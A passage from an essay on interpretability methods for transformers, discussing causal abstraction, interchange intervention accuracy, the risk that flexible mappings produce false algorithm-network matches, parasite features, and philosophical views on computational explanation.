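These successes don't need the new frameworks, though. The symmetry follows in one line from the fact that a head computes each query from a single token, and the separation of QK and OV circuits already implies that attention weights and value vectors have different roles. A general account can also leave out a difference that matters. For example, the formal semantics treats softmax and its alternatives alike, although only softmax forces the attention sink in Ran-Milo's proof. Giunti and Garavaglia themselves cite Sam Whitman McGrath and Jacob Russin, who stress that implementation differences can matter to an explanation even when several mechanisms can realise the same function.

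A highly abstract account can still make predictions. The short RASP programs of Zhou and colleagues don't refer to the weights, but they predict which tasks a transformer will still handle on longer inputs. Category theory can also include interventions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) uses it to define when one causal model is an abstraction of another.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard. A simple algorithm must match the network under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write both the network $\mathcal{L}$ and the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ as sets of variables with rules for computing them. A function $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and $\omega$ translates interventions. The match is exact if, for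 every intervention $i$ in a chosen set,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Researchers can intervene on the network and translate the result into the algorithm's variables, then check whether it matches what they get by translating the intervention and running the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between the two results doesn't reveal where the network represents each variable. A stronger form of abstraction, called constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each variable its own separate part of the network.

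Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a+b+c$, and researchers propose that it first computes $a+b$ and then adds $c$. They suspect that a certain group of neurons holds $a+b$. They run the network on 5 + 3 + 1 and record those neurons, then run it on 1 + 2 + 4 and overwrite the same neurons with the recorded values. The same swap in the algorithm replaces 3 with 8, so it outputs 8 + 4 = 12. The network's answer helps to distinguish several possibilities:

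| Network's answer after the swap | What the neurons would hold |
|---|---|
| 12 | $a+b$ |
| 5 | $b+c$ |
| 9 | the whole sum |
| 7 | nothing that affects the answer |

The network can match the algorithm on a single pair of inputs by luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs. They report the share of pairs on which the two give the same answer, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) and other works call interchange intervention accuracy. A score of 93% could come from scattered errors or from complete failure on one type of sum. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore sorts the inputs into groups within which the swaps nearly always work, then trains a classifier to assign new inputs to these groups.

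Induction could be tested in the same way, with the two-line program for copying as the algorithm. In a text with "Aunt Sally" and "Uncle Bob" that ends in "Aunt", exchanging the previous tokens stored at "Sally" and "Bob" should change the answer from "Sally" to "Bob". This test separates the roles of the two heads, which the more abstract accounts could not do. Sun and Toneva also build their definitions on causal abstraction.

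### When the mapping does the work

Networks rarely store a quantity in its own set of neurons, so distributed alignment search learns a change of coordinates, usually a rotation, and swaps values along the new axes. Geiger and colleagues describe its use on a network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers could not find groups of neurons that represented whether the objects in each pair matched, but they found this information after a rotation.

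Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the change of coordinates can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The most important are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that some internal state produces each possible answer. Because a state then identifies the whole input, a mapping in the addition example could recognise 1 + 2 + 4 and 5 + 3 + 1, and send the swapped combination to any state that makes the network answer 12. The algorithm and the network would agree perfectly, but the mapping would have done the arithmetic.

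They also trained such mappings. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, they used an algorithm that stores which of two orders the names come in. With a nonlinear mapping, the algorithm matched untrained Pythia models with random weights on 100% of swaps. With linear mappings, the match was close to perfect only after the model had finished training. In the task with two pairs of objects, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% even with a nonlinear mapping, so a perfect mapping can be hard to find even where the theorem guarantees that one exists.

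The most common reply is to restrict the mapping to linear functions. If a linear map can extract information, later layers can probably extract it easily too. But some networks may store information in a nonlinear form, which this restriction would miss. Sutter and colleagues also see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

Linear mappings can also produce false matches. Suppose one neuron in the adding network holds the final sum $a+b+c$, and another holds $a+b-c$, which later layers don't use. Half the total of the two values is $a+b$, and half their difference is $c$, so a linear map can recover both.

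| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 + 4 | 7 | −1 |
| 5 + 3 + 1 | 9 | 7 |
| First input, with $a+b$ swapped in from the second | 12 | 4 |

The network outputs 12, as the algorithm predicts, and the prediction is right for every pair of inputs. Yet the network had already finished adding and never uses $a+b$ at this layer. We can see the error by setting the second neuron to zero on both inputs. The ordinary outputs are still 7 and 9, but the swap now gives 8 instead of 12.

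This is a simpler case of something similar to what Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in language models in *Parasite Features*. A parasite feature joins a direction that carries information about the input to a separate direction that steers the output. In their thought experiment, a model has one direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are", and an unused neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. A diagonal direction combines the two, so swapping values along it makes gender appear to determine the verb's number. They found parasite features in two-digit addition and grammatical agreement, using linear mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

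Another reply is to require that a mapping work on new inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their nonlinear mapping on names it had not been trained on, agreement was low. Geiger and colleagues cite a more positive result, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. But testing on new inputs would not expose the false match in the adding network, because that swap works for all numbers. Researchers also have to check whether the network uses the directions that the mapping combines.

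### When a simpler description explains more

The dispute about mappings revives an older one in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if the mapping between physical states and computational steps is loose enough, almost any object implements any computation. David Chalmers replied that an object implements a computation only if its parts also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the 2025 theorem as a stronger form of Putnam's argument, because it holds even with this causal requirement.

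They accept the theorem's consequence and still call such a match an implementation. Researchers could, in principle, use even a strange mapping to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. Like James Woodward and other philosophers, they hold that an explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome and answers questions about what would have happened otherwise. For one fixed system on a fixed set of inputs, they find it hard to see what more anyone could want from an explanation. In practice, though, researchers have seen only a sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do on new inputs or after more training. A higher-level description explains better if it is compact and helps to predict those cases. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method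 should also succeed with arrows.

Geiger and colleagues suggest that a slightly inaccurate description of a network may explain more than an exact one. Suppose a network follows a simple algorithm except on one input. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exception would match the network exactly, but the simple one lets us call the exception a mistake and may predict new behaviour better.

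Other philosophers set different conditions for an explanation. Jerry Fodor held that there is no computation without representation, so a computational explanation must also say what the internal states represent. Giunti and Garavaglia's semantics would supply the structure of such an explanation but not its content, because it doesn't determine which property any entry stands for. Nicholas Shea's work supports attributing representations to a network only where they are central to how it generalises. Angela Potochnik and others hold that the quality of an explanation depends on the aims and background knowledge of its users, so no single level of abstraction is best for everyone.

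The two abstract accounts of attention generalise across models, whereas Geiger and colleagues are mainly concerned with generalising to new inputs for a given system. A statement true of every attention head can explain what heads have in common, but not why the model answered "Sally". The rule "find the last occurrence of this word and copy what followed" explains that answer better, because it also covers names nobody has tested. The weights become more useful where the rule gives no answer or a wrong one. If a text mentions both "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt Mary" before the final "Aunt", the rule picks the later name, but a real head may divide its attention between them, and only the attention scores determine how.
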